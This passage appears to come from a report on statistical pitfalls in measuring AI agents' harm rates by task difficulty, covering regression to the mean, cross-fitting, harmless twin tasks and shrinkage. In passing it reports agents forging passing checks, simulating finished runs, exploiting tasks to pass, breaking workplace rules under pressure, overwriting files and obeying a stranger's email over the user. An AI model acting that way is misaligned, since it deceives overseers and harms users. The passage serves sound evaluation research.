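The slope has the opposite sign when harm helps the agent pass. In the earlier example, the agent succeeds honestly in 20% of rollouts, passes by using an exploit in 30% and fails in 50%. If these rates hold for every task and the exploit is the harm, the true harm rate is 30%.

If exploits count as solves, 60% of passes are harmful. Using the same rollouts to group tasks and measure harm then gives a harm rate of 60% for tasks with five passes and 0% for tasks with none. If exploits count as failures, 37.5% of failures are harmful, and the same method makes harm appear to fall as the solve rate rises. Changing the scoring rule therefore reverses the false trend but doesn't remove it. Held-out rollouts give a harm rate of 30% in every group under either rule.

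Successful rollouts are less likely to contain harm on some benchmarks and more likely to on others. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) used airline tasks on which a program compares the final database with the expected one, so a forbidden change often fails the task as well. In one set of rollouts, only 1 of 152 successes contained a violation. On AgentDojo, which covers tasks such as banking, 71 of 570 successes contained one. In 26 of those 71, the forbidden action was the one the task had requested. Rahman and colleagues also found agents that forged a passing check or simulated a finished run.

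Harm and success are hardest to separate in *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). In each of its 97 scenarios, a user's goal conflicts with a workplace rule. In one kind of task, a payment still lacks its second signature and no approver is available. The agent can fully meet the goal only by breaking the rule. Twelve open-weight models broke rules written in internal documents in 32.2% of runs, and in 43.6% when the harness added pressure to finish.

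Sorting these tasks by pass rate would show the most harm on the tasks that the models "solve" most often. Held-out rollouts would not help, because the pass rate largely measures how often the models break the rule. The evaluator has to measure difficulty on a version of the task without the rule.

### Harm given the outcome and harm given the difficulty

In the first example, the harm rate is 20% given failure, 0% given success, and 10% given a solve probability of 0.5. All three figures are correct, but the first two are conditional on the rollout's outcome and the third is conditional on the task's solve probability.

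The harm rate among runs with the same outcome matters after a run, when someone has to decide whether to trust the result. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a judge model flagged 32 airline runs by GPT-5 that had earned full marks, and a review confirmed violations, such as offering unauthorized compensation, in 30 of them. These counts do not show whether the agent misbehaves more on hard tasks.

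The harm rate at a given solve probability is useful for deciding, before a run, whether to give an agent a task of known difficulty. It is also the right figure for comparing models under equal pressure, because it includes both successful and failed rollouts.

Conditioning on the outcome can reverse a finding. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared the lengths of failed and successful coding runs. Every agent took more steps when it failed, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But agents fail more often on hard tasks, which take more steps whatever the outcome. When the researchers compared different agents on the same task, those that succeeded took more steps than those that failed.

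Evaluators can check whether the outcome matters for harm by comparing passing and failing rollouts of the same task by the same agent. *APEX-Agents* (2026) made this comparison for tool use. It ran each of 3,840 agent-task pairs eight times, and 937 pairs had both a pass and a failure. Comparing harm rates in the same way estimates h_f − h_s, the gap that causes the false slope. But this estimate covers only tasks with mixed results, and the gap may be different on tasks that the agent almost never solves.

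Shared rollouts would give the correct relation between harm and difficulty if h_s and h_f were each the same on every task, because c/K could then replace p in the formula for h. But the evaluator could then report the two rates and skip the strata. Stratifying is useful because an agent may behave differently when it fails an easy task than when it fails one it has almost no chance of solving.

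### Splitting the rollouts

The simplest remedy is to set the strata with K rollouts and measure harm on R new ones. The main drawback is that the first K rollouts then contribute nothing to the harm rate, though nobody has to grade them for harm.

The rollouts used to set the strata and the rollouts used to measure harm should come from different sessions. An outage during one session can make the agent fail more tasks and also try more forbidden workarounds, and splitting that session's rollouts at random would leave the outage's effects in both sets. With a two-stage or sequential design, the harm rollouts should also be new, because earlier results determined how many rollouts each task received.

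Evaluators can also split old data if someone recorded both the outcome and any harm for each rollout. *Compound Estimation for Binomials* (2025) describes a way to divide one success count at random into two independent counts with the same underlying probability, which helps to check how well the strata reproduce. But if the record contains only totals, such as four successes and two harmful rollouts out of ten, evaluators can't tell which half the harm belongs to.

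### Cross-fitting

*Cross-fitting* uses every rollout both to set the strata and to measure harm. With ten rollouts per task, the evaluator sets the strata with the first five and measures harm on the last five, then swaps the two halves and averages the two harm rates for each stratum. The name comes from *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), which presents the method as a way to avoid losing data to a plain split.

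A task can land in the low stratum in one half of the rollouts and the middle stratum in the other, and it then counts once in each. Standard errors have to account for this, for example by resampling whole tasks and repeating the entire procedure.

Splitting the rollouts into two halves makes the strata noisier, because five rollouts set each label instead of ten. Using more blocks reduces this problem. With 15 rollouts in three blocks of five, each block is used once to measure harm, while the other ten rollouts set the label.

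In the 200-task, two-model study costed earlier, cross-fitting and a plain split into ten and five both take 6,000 rollouts. Cross-fitting measures harm on three times as many of them, and grading the extra 4,000 at 10 cents each costs $400. It adds little precision when a few tasks account for most of the harm. With 40 tasks in the middle stratum and a harm rate of 15%, the standard error falls from about 3.7 to 3.3 percentage points if the ICC for harm is 0.3, and from 2.5 to 1.5 if the ICC is 0.

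### Harmless twins

A third remedy is to estimate p on a harmless twin of each task and measure harm on the risky version. The twin offers no opportunity for the harm in question, so harm cannot affect the solve count. This works even when harm is the only way to pass the risky version, but it requires building twins that are as hard as the risky versions.

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) built 45 risky tasks from 40 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work, by changing only the environment and not the instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to save slides as "pre.pptx" on the desktop, where another presentation with that name already exists. The agent can save the slides under a different name or overwrite the old file.

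The study used only tasks that its agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete in the original version, so that inability would not affect the results. The agent completed 28 of the 45 risky versions safely (62.2%) and 17 unsafely (37.8%). When a guardrail model checked each action in advance, safe completions stayed at 62.2%, unsafe completions fell to 33.3%, and the guardrail stopped 4.4% of runs.

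Without the guardrail, the two figures add up to 100%, so the agent reached the original goal in all 45 runs despite the hazards. The 95% lower bound on the average completion rate is about 94%. The risky versions initially appear as easy as their twins.

But 17 of those completions took the unsafe route, which the researchers often made the easier one. The twin may therefore overstate how easily the agent could have finished safely. The individual changes also vary in their effect on difficulty:

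- Turning on automatic time synchronization before asking for a new time zone adds almost no work.
- Planting wrong values in a report's results table means that the agent has to check existing work as well as add to it.
- Removing two slides from a presentation probably makes the task easier.
- Supplying an invalid extension file makes the requested installation impossible, so a good result can only mean handling the failure well.

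OSGuard's tasks are best treated as a sample from the high stratum for one agent. Some may not belong in that stratum even for that agent, because an agent with a 50% chance of solving a task (p = 0.5) has the same chance of passing a single screening run. Stratifying the tasks for another model would require running that model on the original tasks.

Hazards can make a task much harder. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) planted up to four hazards in everyday app tasks. Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% on the hazard-free twins to 31.3% with all the hazards present. For Claude Fable 5.1, it fell from 96.6% to 56.0%.

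Part of that drop comes from misconduct, since an agent that obeys a stranger's email over its user's instructions also fails the task. But one hazard, a server error that leaves the agent unsure whether its change went through, makes the task harder. This error caused the largest loss for the weaker models, 34% of the tasks they had passed. For the stronger models, the largest loss, 55%, came from instructions given by someone other than the user. A twin could therefore overstate solve probability more for weak models than for strong ones, which would distort the comparison of their harm rates at equal difficulty.

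The safest twins to use require the same steps as the risky task. In the spa-booking task from Zhou and colleagues, the twin changes only the water temperature, from 40 °C to 32 °C. An agent does harm there by completing the booking as asked, so its completion rate on the twins shows how often it is able to do the harm. UI-TARS-1.5-7B did the harm in 45.8% of risky runs and completed 60.0% of the twins, while OpenCUA-32B did the harm in 82.2% and completed 98.7%. Dividing harm by twin completion gives 76% and 83%, so most of the gap in harm rates seems to come from ability. This adjustment is rough because it uses averages over all tasks and one run of each version.

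Caution can also lower a twin's solve rate. Claude Opus 5 stopped without finishing on 23.8% to 32.5% of these harmless tasks, depending on its settings. Evaluators should treat such stops like refusals.

Lee and colleagues also made a version of each scenario in which the same action is permitted. Of the models tested, the small model gpt-oss-20b took the action least often in these versions, which suggests that it sometimes behaved well in the risky versions only because it was unable to take the action. However, they ran the permitted versions only without the pressure to finish, and that pressure raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41. We therefore cannot use results from the permitted versions to estimate p for the runs under pressure.

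If the risky version has a safe route, an evaluator can test a sample of twins by adding the constraint, such as "do not overwrite existing files", to the user's instructions in the risky version. The solve rate among rollouts that obey the constraint measures how hard the safe route is. If that rate is well below the twin's solve rate, the twin is too easy.

### Errors that remain in the strata

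Measuring harm on held-out rollouts removes the link between chance in the solve results and chance in the harm results, but it does not move any task to its correct stratum. In the first example, 19% of the tasks are still labeled "low", though all have p = 0.5. The error is invisible there only because every task has the same harm rate.

Suppose instead that half the tasks are hard, with p = 0.1 and a harm rate of 20%, and half are easier, with p = 0.5 and a harm rate of 5%. After five rollouts, the low stratum contains 92% of the hard tasks and 19% of the easier ones. Held-out rollouts correctly measure the harm rate of that mixture, 17.5%, but the hard tasks that belong in the stratum have a harm rate of 20%.

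Cross-fitting has the same limit. In simulations from *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025), it helped relatively little unless the final estimate was also insensitive to small errors in the first step. A harm rate within strata is sensitive to such errors. The mix of true difficulties in each stratum also depends on how a model's solve probabilities are distributed, so two models that behave identically at every difficulty can still show different harm rates.

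## How noisy strata create false differences between strong and weak models

Suppose a weak model and a strong model each solve one of their tasks in two of five rollouts. Both tasks go into the middle stratum, but the strong model probably has a higher true solve probability on its task. Most tasks are hard for the weak model, so its two successes were probably partly good luck, while most are easy for the strong model, so its three failures were probably partly bad luck. If harm becomes rarer as tasks get easier, the strong model will appear less harmful than the weak one even when both have the same harm rate at every solve probability. Held-out rollouts do not prevent this, because the tasks being compared still differ in true difficulty.

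### Regression to the mean

Galton described this statistical effect in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), where he compared the heights of about 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. He scaled up the women's heights by 8% and averaged each mother and father into a "mid-parental" height. Children deviated from the population average only about two-thirds as far as their parents did. Children of parents 3 inches above average were about 2 inches above it, and children of short parents were closer to average in the same proportion.

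This regression appears whenever two measurements are imperfectly related and someone picks out cases that are extreme on one of them. Galton thought it happened because children inherit partly from remote ancestors, who are average as a group and dilute the parents' contribution. But his data showed regression in the other direction too, since the parents of an exceptionally tall man deviated from the average only about a third as far as he did. Children's heights cannot influence their parents' heights, so the effect does not depend on inheritance.

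When chance affects each of two measurements of the same thing, the two are imperfectly correlated. *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide for medical researchers, warns that natural variation in repeated data can then look like real change. The effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when researchers follow up only a subsample chosen by its first measurement. Sorting tasks by their observed solve rates selects them in the same way.

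Cohen (1995), in *Regression Effects*, gives an example for AI research. A researcher runs a program on 100 problems, modifies it, and saves money by testing the new version on only the ten problems with the worst scores. The scores rise, but they would probably have risen without the modification, because some of them were low by bad luck and a score of zero can only stay the same or go up.

How far a task's score moves on a second measurement depends on how much chance affected the first. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) trained two coding models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, and dropped a task from training the first time a model solved it in all eight rollouts of a batch. A task with a solve probability of 0.8 passes that test by luck 17% of the time, and one with 0.9 does so 43% of the time, so the models might not have mastered many of the dropped tasks. To check, *Arctic-SWE* reran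 900 dropped tasks for each model, four times per task. Average scores across the three sources of tasks ranged from 0.95 to 0.97 for the smaller model and from 0.96 to 0.97 for the larger one.

The average score on the dropped tasks had therefore fallen only about 3 to 5 points from perfect. The models had kept training in the meantime, so this drop doesn't measure chance alone, but it suggests that most of these tasks really were easy. After another 150 training steps, the smaller model's average on the same tasks fell to about 0.85. Regression to the mean cannot explain this second drop, because nobody had selected the tasks by their scores on the first retest. The researchers attribute it to forgetting, including a growing tendency to produce malformed output.

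### Why the two models regress toward different averages

Before he studied families, Galton grew plants from seeds of different sizes. The offspring of large seeds were smaller than their parents, and the offspring of small seeds were larger. They converged on a size considerably smaller than the average of the bag he had bought, similar to that of an average seed from plants that had sown themselves. Cases regress toward the average of the population they come from, which may differ from the average of the sample.

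Even if a strong model and a weak model attempt the same 200 tasks, those tasks are two populations in this sense, because solve probability depends on both the model and the task. Suppose every task has a solve probability of either 0.2 or 0.7, and three-quarters of the tasks are at 0.2 for the weak model, compared with one-quarter for the strong model. A task at 0.2 produces exactly two successes in five rollouts 20% of the time, and a task at 0.7 does so 13% of the time. Among tasks with two successes, 82% of the weak model's are therefore at 0.2, compared with 34% of the strong model's. The average solve probability of these tasks, which are matched on observed successes, is 0.29 for the weak model and 0.53 for the strong model.

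Thorndike's *Regression Fallacies in the Matched Groups Experiment* (1942) identified the problem in experiments that match people from populations with different averages. Regression toward the mean produces systematic differences between the matched groups, and the size and direction of these differences depend on how the parent populations differ. Breaugh and Arnold's *Controlling Nuisance Variables by Using a Matched-Groups Design* calls this "regression toward different means" and uses simulations to show how it limits matching as a control method.

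### A false gap at the same observed solve rate

The size of the error can be worked out exactly for an invented pair of models. Both have the same harm rate at every solve probability:

$$h(p) = 0.30 - 0.25p$$

Each model does harm in 30% of rollouts on tasks it never solves and in 5% on tasks it always solves. At equal p, the models have the same true harm rate.

The models differ only in ability. The weak model's solve probabilities follow a beta distribution with a = 0.25 and b = 0.75, so it solves 25% of rollouts on average. The strong model has a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, so it solves 75% on average. Both distributions have a+b = 1, which corresponds to an ICC of 0.5. A gap this large is realistic, since GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and Kimi K3.1 at low effort were slightly further apart on CoworkerBench.

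The evaluator runs each task K times and sees c successes. Before those rollouts, the relative likelihood of each value of p is p^(a−1)(1−p)^(b−1), the shape of the beta distribution. The likelihood of c successes in K rollouts is proportional to p^c(1−p)^(K−c). Multiplying the two gives

$$p^{a+c-1}(1-p)^{b+K-c-1}$$

which is another beta distribution, with parameters a+c and b+K−c. Its mean is the expected solve probability of a task with c successes:

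$$E[p \mid c] = \frac{a+c}{a+b+K}$$

With two successes in five attempts, the estimated solve rate is 2.25/6 = 0.375 for the weak model and 2.75/6 = 0.458 for the strong one, although the observed rate is 0.4 for both. On held-out rollouts of such tasks, the weak model does harm 20.6% of the time and the strong model 18.5%. The gap is 2.1 percentage points, even though the two models behave identically.

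The gap is the same for every number of successes, though the models have very different numbers of tasks in each row.

| Successes in five | Weak model's tasks (%) | Strong model's tasks (%) | Expected p, weak | Expected p, strong | Harm rate, weak (%) | Harm rate, strong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.6 | 8.1 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| 1 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 24.8 | 22.7 |
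| 2 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 20.6 | 18.5 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 16.5 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 12.3 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 53.6 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 8.1 | 6.0 |

To see where the 2.1 points come from, write μ for the model's average solve probability, a/(a+b), and rearrange the expected value as a weighted average:

$$E[p \mid c] = \frac{K}{a+b+K}\cdot\frac{c}{K} + \frac{a+b}{a+b+K}\cdot\mu$$

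The first part is the task's own record, and the second is the model's average, which counts for as much as a+b extra rollouts. When two models have the same observed rate and the same a+b, the first part cancels out of the difference between them. If the harm rate changes by a constant amount β for each unit of p, the false gap (strong minus weak) is

$$\beta\,(\mu_{strong}-\mu_{weak})\,\frac{a+b}{a+b+K}$$

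In the example, β is −0.25 and the averages differ by 0.5. The product is −12.5 points, which is also the gap in a raw comparison of all rollouts (11.25% for the strong model and 23.75% for the weak one). The last factor is the share of that gap that remains when we compare the models at equal observed rates. The table gives the size of the remaining gap.

| Rollouts per task | Share of the raw gap that survives | False gap (points) |
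|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 17% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 9% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.6 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.25 |

Five rollouts per task remove five-sixths of the distortion that difficulty causes, but the remaining sixth looks just like a real finding. An evaluator who sees a gap of 12.5 points shrink to 2.1 after matching could easily conclude that difficulty explained most of the gap and that conduct explains the rest.

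### Gaps across whole strata

Evaluators usually pool tasks with similar numbers of successes into strata. With five rollouts, the low stratum contains tasks with zero or one success. Pooling raises the false gap there to 3.2 points, because tasks with no successes make up 79% of the weak model's low stratum but only 53% of the strong model's.

| Stratum, K = 5 | Harm rate, weak (%) | Harm rate, strong (%) | False gap (points) |
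|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28.1 | 24.9 | 3.2 |
| Middle | 18.8 | 16.3 | 2.5 |
| High | 10.1 | 6.9 | 3.2 |

Misclassification also affects the models unequally. About 13% of the tasks labeled low for the weak model have a true solve probability above 0.2, compared with 42% for the strong model. The strong model has few tasks it almost never solves and many it solves fairly often, so easier tasks mislabeled by chance make up much more of its low stratum.

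Part of the false gap would remain even if the evaluator knew every solve probability exactly, because the two models' tasks can differ in average p within the same stratum. In the low stratum, which runs from 0 to 0.2, the weak model's tasks have an average p of 0.04 and the strong model's tasks 0.09, which is enough to produce a gap of 1.2 points. In the middle stratum, the averages are 0.47 and 0.53, and the gap is 1.7 points.

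| Rollouts per task | False gap, low or high stratum (points) | False gap, middle stratum (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| p known exactly | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The last row shows the false gap caused by wide strata alone, and any excess over it in the other rows comes from noisy estimates. With five rollouts, noise accounts for 2.0 of the 3.2 points in the low stratum but only 0.8 of the 2.5 in the middle one, where width is the larger cause. Going from five rollouts to 20 therefore removes a good part of the false gap at the extremes and much less of it in the middle.

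Narrowing the strata reduces the false gap caused by their width, which more rollouts cannot remove. The gap shrinks roughly with the square of the width. If the evaluator knew p exactly and divided the middle stratum into three equal parts, the false gap in each part would be about 0.2 points instead of 1.7.

With five rollouts per task, though, narrower strata help little. The middle stratum contains only tasks with two or three successes, and separating them lowers the false gap only from 2.5 points to 2.1, because noise produces a 2.1-point gap even among tasks with the same observed success rate. Narrow strata help only when there are enough rollouts to tell which stratum a task belongs in.

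### What sets the direction and size of the false gap

When the harm rate falls steadily as tasks get easier, the weak model looks worse than it should. If harm requires skill, so that its rate rises with p, the strong model looks worse than it should. Replacing the harm curve with h(p) = 0.05 + 0.25p reverses the direction of every gap in the tables above but leaves its size the same. If the harm rate doesn't depend on p, there is no false gap, however noisy the strata are.

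A false difference can also hide a real one. Suppose the strong model's true harm rate is 2.5 points higher than the weak model's at every solve probability. In the original example with five rollouts, the middle stratum would show no difference, and the strong model would appear slightly less harmful in the low and high strata.

The false gap at equal observed solve rates is proportional to the difference between the two models' average solve rates. If the averages are 0.60 and 0.70, the difference is 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the false gap falls from 2.1 points to about 0.4. Comparisons between models of similar strength are therefore fairly safe, and the false gap is largest when comparing the strongest and weakest models in a study.

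The spread of solve probabilities matters at least as much. In the table, the average solve rates stay at 0.25 and 0.75 while the ICC varies. The lowest ICC, 0.12, is the value calculated for Grok 4.7 on banking tasks.

| ICC | False gap at equal observed rates, K = 5 (points) | K = 20 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.12 | 7.4 | 3.4 |

When the ICC is low, a task's record contains little information, so its expected solve probability stays close to the model's average. Even 20 rollouts then leave a larger false gap than five rollouts do at an ICC of 0.5.

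Models with the same average ability can show false gaps if solve rates vary more across tasks for one model than for the other. GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 solved similar shares of the banking rollouts (43% and 37%), but their fitted values of a+b are 0.3 and 7.7. Suppose both have the harm curve from the example, and the evaluator runs each task five times.

| Successes in five | Expected p, Sol | Expected p, Grok | Harm rate, Sol (%) | Harm rate, Grok (%) |
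|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 29.4 | 24.4 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 20.0 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 5.8 | 14.5 |

Sol and Grok behave alike by construction, but Sol looks 5.0 points more harmful among tasks with no successes, and Grok looks 8.7 points more harmful among tasks with five. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that Sol oversteps under pressure and Grok oversteps when tasks are easy. Grok's extreme results are mostly luck, so at both extremes its tasks' true solve rates tend to be much closer to its average than the observed rates are. The short formula for the false gap doesn't apply here because it requires both models to have the same a+b, so the evaluator has to calculate the expected solve probability separately for each model.

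### Why a larger study does not help

Adding tasks doesn't reduce the false gap, because each new task's solve rate is also noisy and the average error stays the same. The standard error of the harm rate does shrink, so a larger study makes the false gap look more certain.

The table gives the chance that a two-sided test at the 5% level finds a significant difference in the low stratum of the example. The calculation assumes that every held-out harm rollout comes from a different task, so the rollouts are independent.

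| Harm rollouts per model in the stratum | Chance of a false finding, strata set with K = 5 | Chance of a false finding, strata set with K = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 6% |
| 500 | 21% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 62% | 24% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 79% |

A valid test would give 5% in every cell. Small studies come close only because they are too imprecise to detect a false gap of 3.2 points. Raising K from five to 20 reduces that gap to 1.8 points, so the problem still appears, but at larger study sizes.

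Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) found the same pattern in psychology in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. In their illustration, swimming pool deaths rise on days when shops sell more ice cream, because both depend on the heat. They simulated 120 days with heat recorded only as people's ratings of how hot it felt. These ratings had a *reliability* of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variation reflected real differences in temperature. The correlation between ice cream sales and deaths was 0.49 before controlling for the ratings and 0.33 afterwards. Controlling for the actual temperature reduced it to −0.02. Over 10,000 repeats of the simulation, controlling for the ratings left a false association 92% of the time.

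Their error rates rise with sample size even when the underlying associations are weaker. With a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, a study of 30 people with correlations of 0.6 has a 7% chance of a false finding, while a study of 30,000 people with correlations of only 0.2 has a 25% chance. With a reliability of 0.4, the chances are 12% and 76%.

Observed solve rates also have a reliability, equal to K/(a+b+K), and the share of the raw gap that survives is one minus that reliability. Five rollouts at an ICC of 0.5 give a reliability of 0.83, which is slightly better than psychology's usual standard but still not enough for a large study. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false findings become rare when reliability is close to zero, because measurements that are almost pure noise show no associations. That result does not apply to comparisons of agents, because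 the evaluator always knows which model produced a rollout. If the solve rates are almost pure noise, the model's identity still predicts harm and nearly the whole raw gap survives.

Replacing the strata with a regression does not avoid the problem either. In the example, regressing harm on the observed solve rate and the identity of the model would attribute 2.1 points to the model, the same as the gap at equal observed rates. *Why Matching, Analysis of Covariance, and Multiple Regression Analysis Generally Fail* (O'Connor, 1973) makes this argument for educational research, where all three methods are subject to the same regression fallacy.

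O'Connor goes further and argues that the fundamental problem is that members of natural groups tend to regress toward their own group's mean, not measurement error itself. In the invented example, measurement error explains the whole gap at equal observed rates, because harm depends only on p. O'Connor's point still applies to real tasks, because one model's hard tasks may offer different opportunities for harm from another's even if the evaluator measures p perfectly.

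### When the harm curve bends

When the harm curve is straight, the false gap depends only on the average p of each group of tasks, but when the curve bends, the gap is largest where the curve is steepest. Suppose harm is concentrated on nearly impossible tasks, with h(p) = 0.30(1−p)⁴. For the same two models and five rollouts, the false gap is 6.6 points among tasks with no successes and 0.1 points among tasks with five. The evaluator would find a large difference between the models on the tasks where an honest route is hardest to find, which is also where many people would expect a real difference.

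A harm curve can also rise and then fall, as it would if misconduct were most common on tasks at the edge of a model's ability. For example, h(p) = 0.05 + 0.6p(1−p) gives a harm rate of 5% at p = 0 and p = 1, and 20% at p = 0.5.

| Comparison, K = 5 | Harm rate, weak (%) | Harm rate, strong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Low stratum | 8.4 | 13.0 |
| Middle stratum | 17.4 | 17.4 |
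| High stratum | 13.0 | 8.4 |

The raw comparison is correct here, and the strata create the false gaps. The strong model's low stratum contains many tasks of middling difficulty, on which harm is common, while the weak model's contains mostly tasks it almost never solves. In the high stratum, the weak model has more of the middling tasks. The width of the strata also contributes to these gaps. Even if p were known exactly, the low stratum would show harm rates of 7.2% for the weak model and 9.6% for the strong one.

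The raw comparison balances perfectly because the example is symmetric. But the example shows that the false gap is not always a smaller version of the raw gap. An evaluator can reasonably assume it is when harm only rises or only falls across the whole scale, but not when harm peaks in the middle.

### Equal error rates and ordered groups

Epidemiologists often divide people into groups with no, low, medium or high exposure to a substance, and some people end up in the wrong group. If the chance of such an error does not depend on whether a person has the disease, the error is called *non-differential*, and a common rule of thumb is that errors of this kind only make effects look smaller. By analogy, an evaluator might expect noisy strata to hide differences between models but never to create them.

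The rule holds on average for two groups. Suppose a group of hard tasks has a harm rate of 30% and an equally large group of easy tasks has a rate of 10%. If a fifth of each group swaps places, the groups will show rates of 26% and 14%, so the difference shrinks from 20 points to 12.

It can fail with three or more groups. According to *Information bias*, a chapter on measurement error from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, non-differential errors can then overstate the risk in an intermediate group and understate it in the highest. They might also reverse the trend across groups, unless the true risk rises steadily with exposure. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* describes a case with three levels in which errors occur only between the second and third. The measured difference between those two levels is too small, provided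 most of the labels are right. The measured difference between either one and the first level can be too small or too large.

The rule is also about a different comparison, the effect of exposure, which corresponds here to how harm changes from one stratum to another. Noise does flatten that trend. For each model in the original example, the true harm rate falls by 21.8 points between the low and high strata, but with five rollouts it appears to fall by 18.0. When the evaluator compares two models within a stratum, however, the aim is to hold difficulty constant, and errors in measuring difficulty cause part of the raw gap between the models to remain.

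The problem remains even if the labeling error rates are the same for both models. Suppose both models have true harm rates of 30%, 15% and 5% in the low, middle and high strata. Of the weak model's tasks, 60% truly belong in the low stratum, 25% in the middle and 15% in the high. For the strong model, the shares are 15%, 25% and 60%. For each model, 80% of tasks get the right label. The mislabeled low and high tasks all go into the middle stratum, and the mislabeled middle tasks are split equally between the other two.

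| Stratum | True harm rate, both models (%) | Measured, weak (%) | Measured, strong (%) | False gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30.0 | 29.3 | 27.4 | 1.8 |
| Middle | 15.0 | 19.3 | 12.9 | 6.4 |
| High | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 1.2 |

The middle stratum has the largest gap because it receives misclassified tasks from both the low and high strata. The weak model has four times as many low tasks as high ones, so most of the tasks misclassified into its middle stratum are hard tasks with a lot of harm. For the strong model, most are easy tasks with little harm. The same error rates therefore overstate the weak model's harm in the middle stratum and understate the strong model's.

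Real error rates also vary within a stratum. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* points out that people close to a boundary are the most likely to land in the wrong group, so the errors depend on the outcome. IARC makes a similar point about dividing a noisy continuous measurement into groups. With five rollouts, a task with p = 0.25 is about three times as likely to land in the low stratum as one with p = 0.5. Under the straight harm curve of the first example, those tasks have harm rates of 23.8% and 17.5%. The middle tasks mislabeled as low therefore have higher harm rates than middle tasks in general, even when the evaluator measures harm on separate rollouts. To predict a false gap, the evaluator needs each model's whole distribution of p, because the share of wrong labels does not show which tasks were mislabeled.

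## Correcting the comparison for noise in the solve estimates

An evaluator can correct a false gap after the rollouts are finished if each task was run more than once. Every correction depends on knowing how noisy the observed solve rates are, which repeated rollouts show. The simplest correction takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet, while the most demanding fits a statistical model to all the solve and harm data at once.

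### A split-half check

Before correcting for noise, the evaluator can test whether the strata are matched on difficulty. To do this, the evaluator splits each task's rollouts into two halves, uses one half to sort the tasks into strata, and uses the other half to calculate each model's solve rate in each stratum. If the two models' solve rates differ within a stratum, that stratum is not matched.

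The table shows the results of this check for the two invented models, which solve 25% and 75% of rollouts and whose harm rates are equal at every solve probability. Five rollouts of each task determine its stratum, and another five are used for the check.

| Stratum | Weak, sorting half (%) | Strong, sorting half (%) | Weak, other half (%) | Strong, other half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.2 | 9.4 | 7.6 | 20.3 |
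| Middle | 49.0 | 51.0 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| High | 90.6 | 95.8 | 79.7 | 92.4 |

In the middle stratum, the observed solve rates differ by 10 points on the half of the data not used for sorting. They look well matched on the sorting half only because sorting forces them to be similar.

The check also gives a rough correction. Between the low and high strata, the weak model's harm rate falls from 28.1% to 10.1% while its solve rate on the other half rises from 7.6% to 79.7%, so harm falls by 0.25 points for each point of solve rate. Multiplying this slope by the 12.7-point solve-rate difference in the low stratum gives 3.2 points, which is the whole false gap in that stratum. The evaluator subtracts this amount from the measured gap. The correction works if harm changes at a constant rate with solve probability.

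An evaluator who measured harm on new rollouts already has the second set of solve results this check needs, because those rollouts also show whether the agent solved each task. If the solve estimates come from harmless twins, the check needs extra rollouts of the twins. Splitting the K original rollouts also works, but the strata it tests are set with only K/2 rollouts, so they are noisier than the final strata.

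A small study can miss a mismatch. With 200 tasks per model, the difference in solve rates has a standard error of about 4.5 points in the low stratum and 7 in the middle stratum. The 10-point mismatch in the middle stratum would therefore usually not be statistically significant, so the evaluator should report the difference with its interval, not just whether the strata passed.

If the harm rate does not change linearly with p, two groups of tasks with the same average p but different spreads of p can have different harm rates. Comparing the two groups on how often two held-out rollouts of the same task both succeed shows whether the spreads match.

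### Shrinkage with a separate prior for each model

*Shrinkage* replaces the observed solve rate with the expected solve probability given the task's record and the model that produced it. When the evaluator estimates the distribution of p from the same data, statisticians call the method *empirical Bayes* and the distribution a *prior*. It takes three steps:

1. Estimate a and b for each model separately, from its mean solve rate and ICC.
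2. Calculate (a+c)/(a+b+K) for every task.
3. Regress the harm rate on held-out rollouts on this estimate and on the model's identity. The coefficient for identity is the corrected gap.

In the example, a task with two successes in five attempts has a shrunken estimate of 0.375 for the weak model and 0.458 for the strong one. For both models and every number of successes, the harm rate at the shrunken estimate lies on the line 0.30 − 0.25p, so the regression finds no difference between the models. The correction is exact because the harm curve is a straight line.

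Fitting one prior to both models' tasks together would leave the false gap unchanged. The pooled tasks have a mean of 0.5 and an ICC of 0.625, so a = b = 0.3, and a task with two successes gets an estimate of 0.41 whichever model attempted it. The regression therefore still compares tasks with the same number of successes, and the gap stays at 2.1 points.

Re-sorting tasks into strata by their shrunken estimates is also a mistake. With cuts at 0.2 and 0.8, the middle stratum would contain all tasks with one to four successes, and its false gap would grow from 2.5 to 4.5 points.

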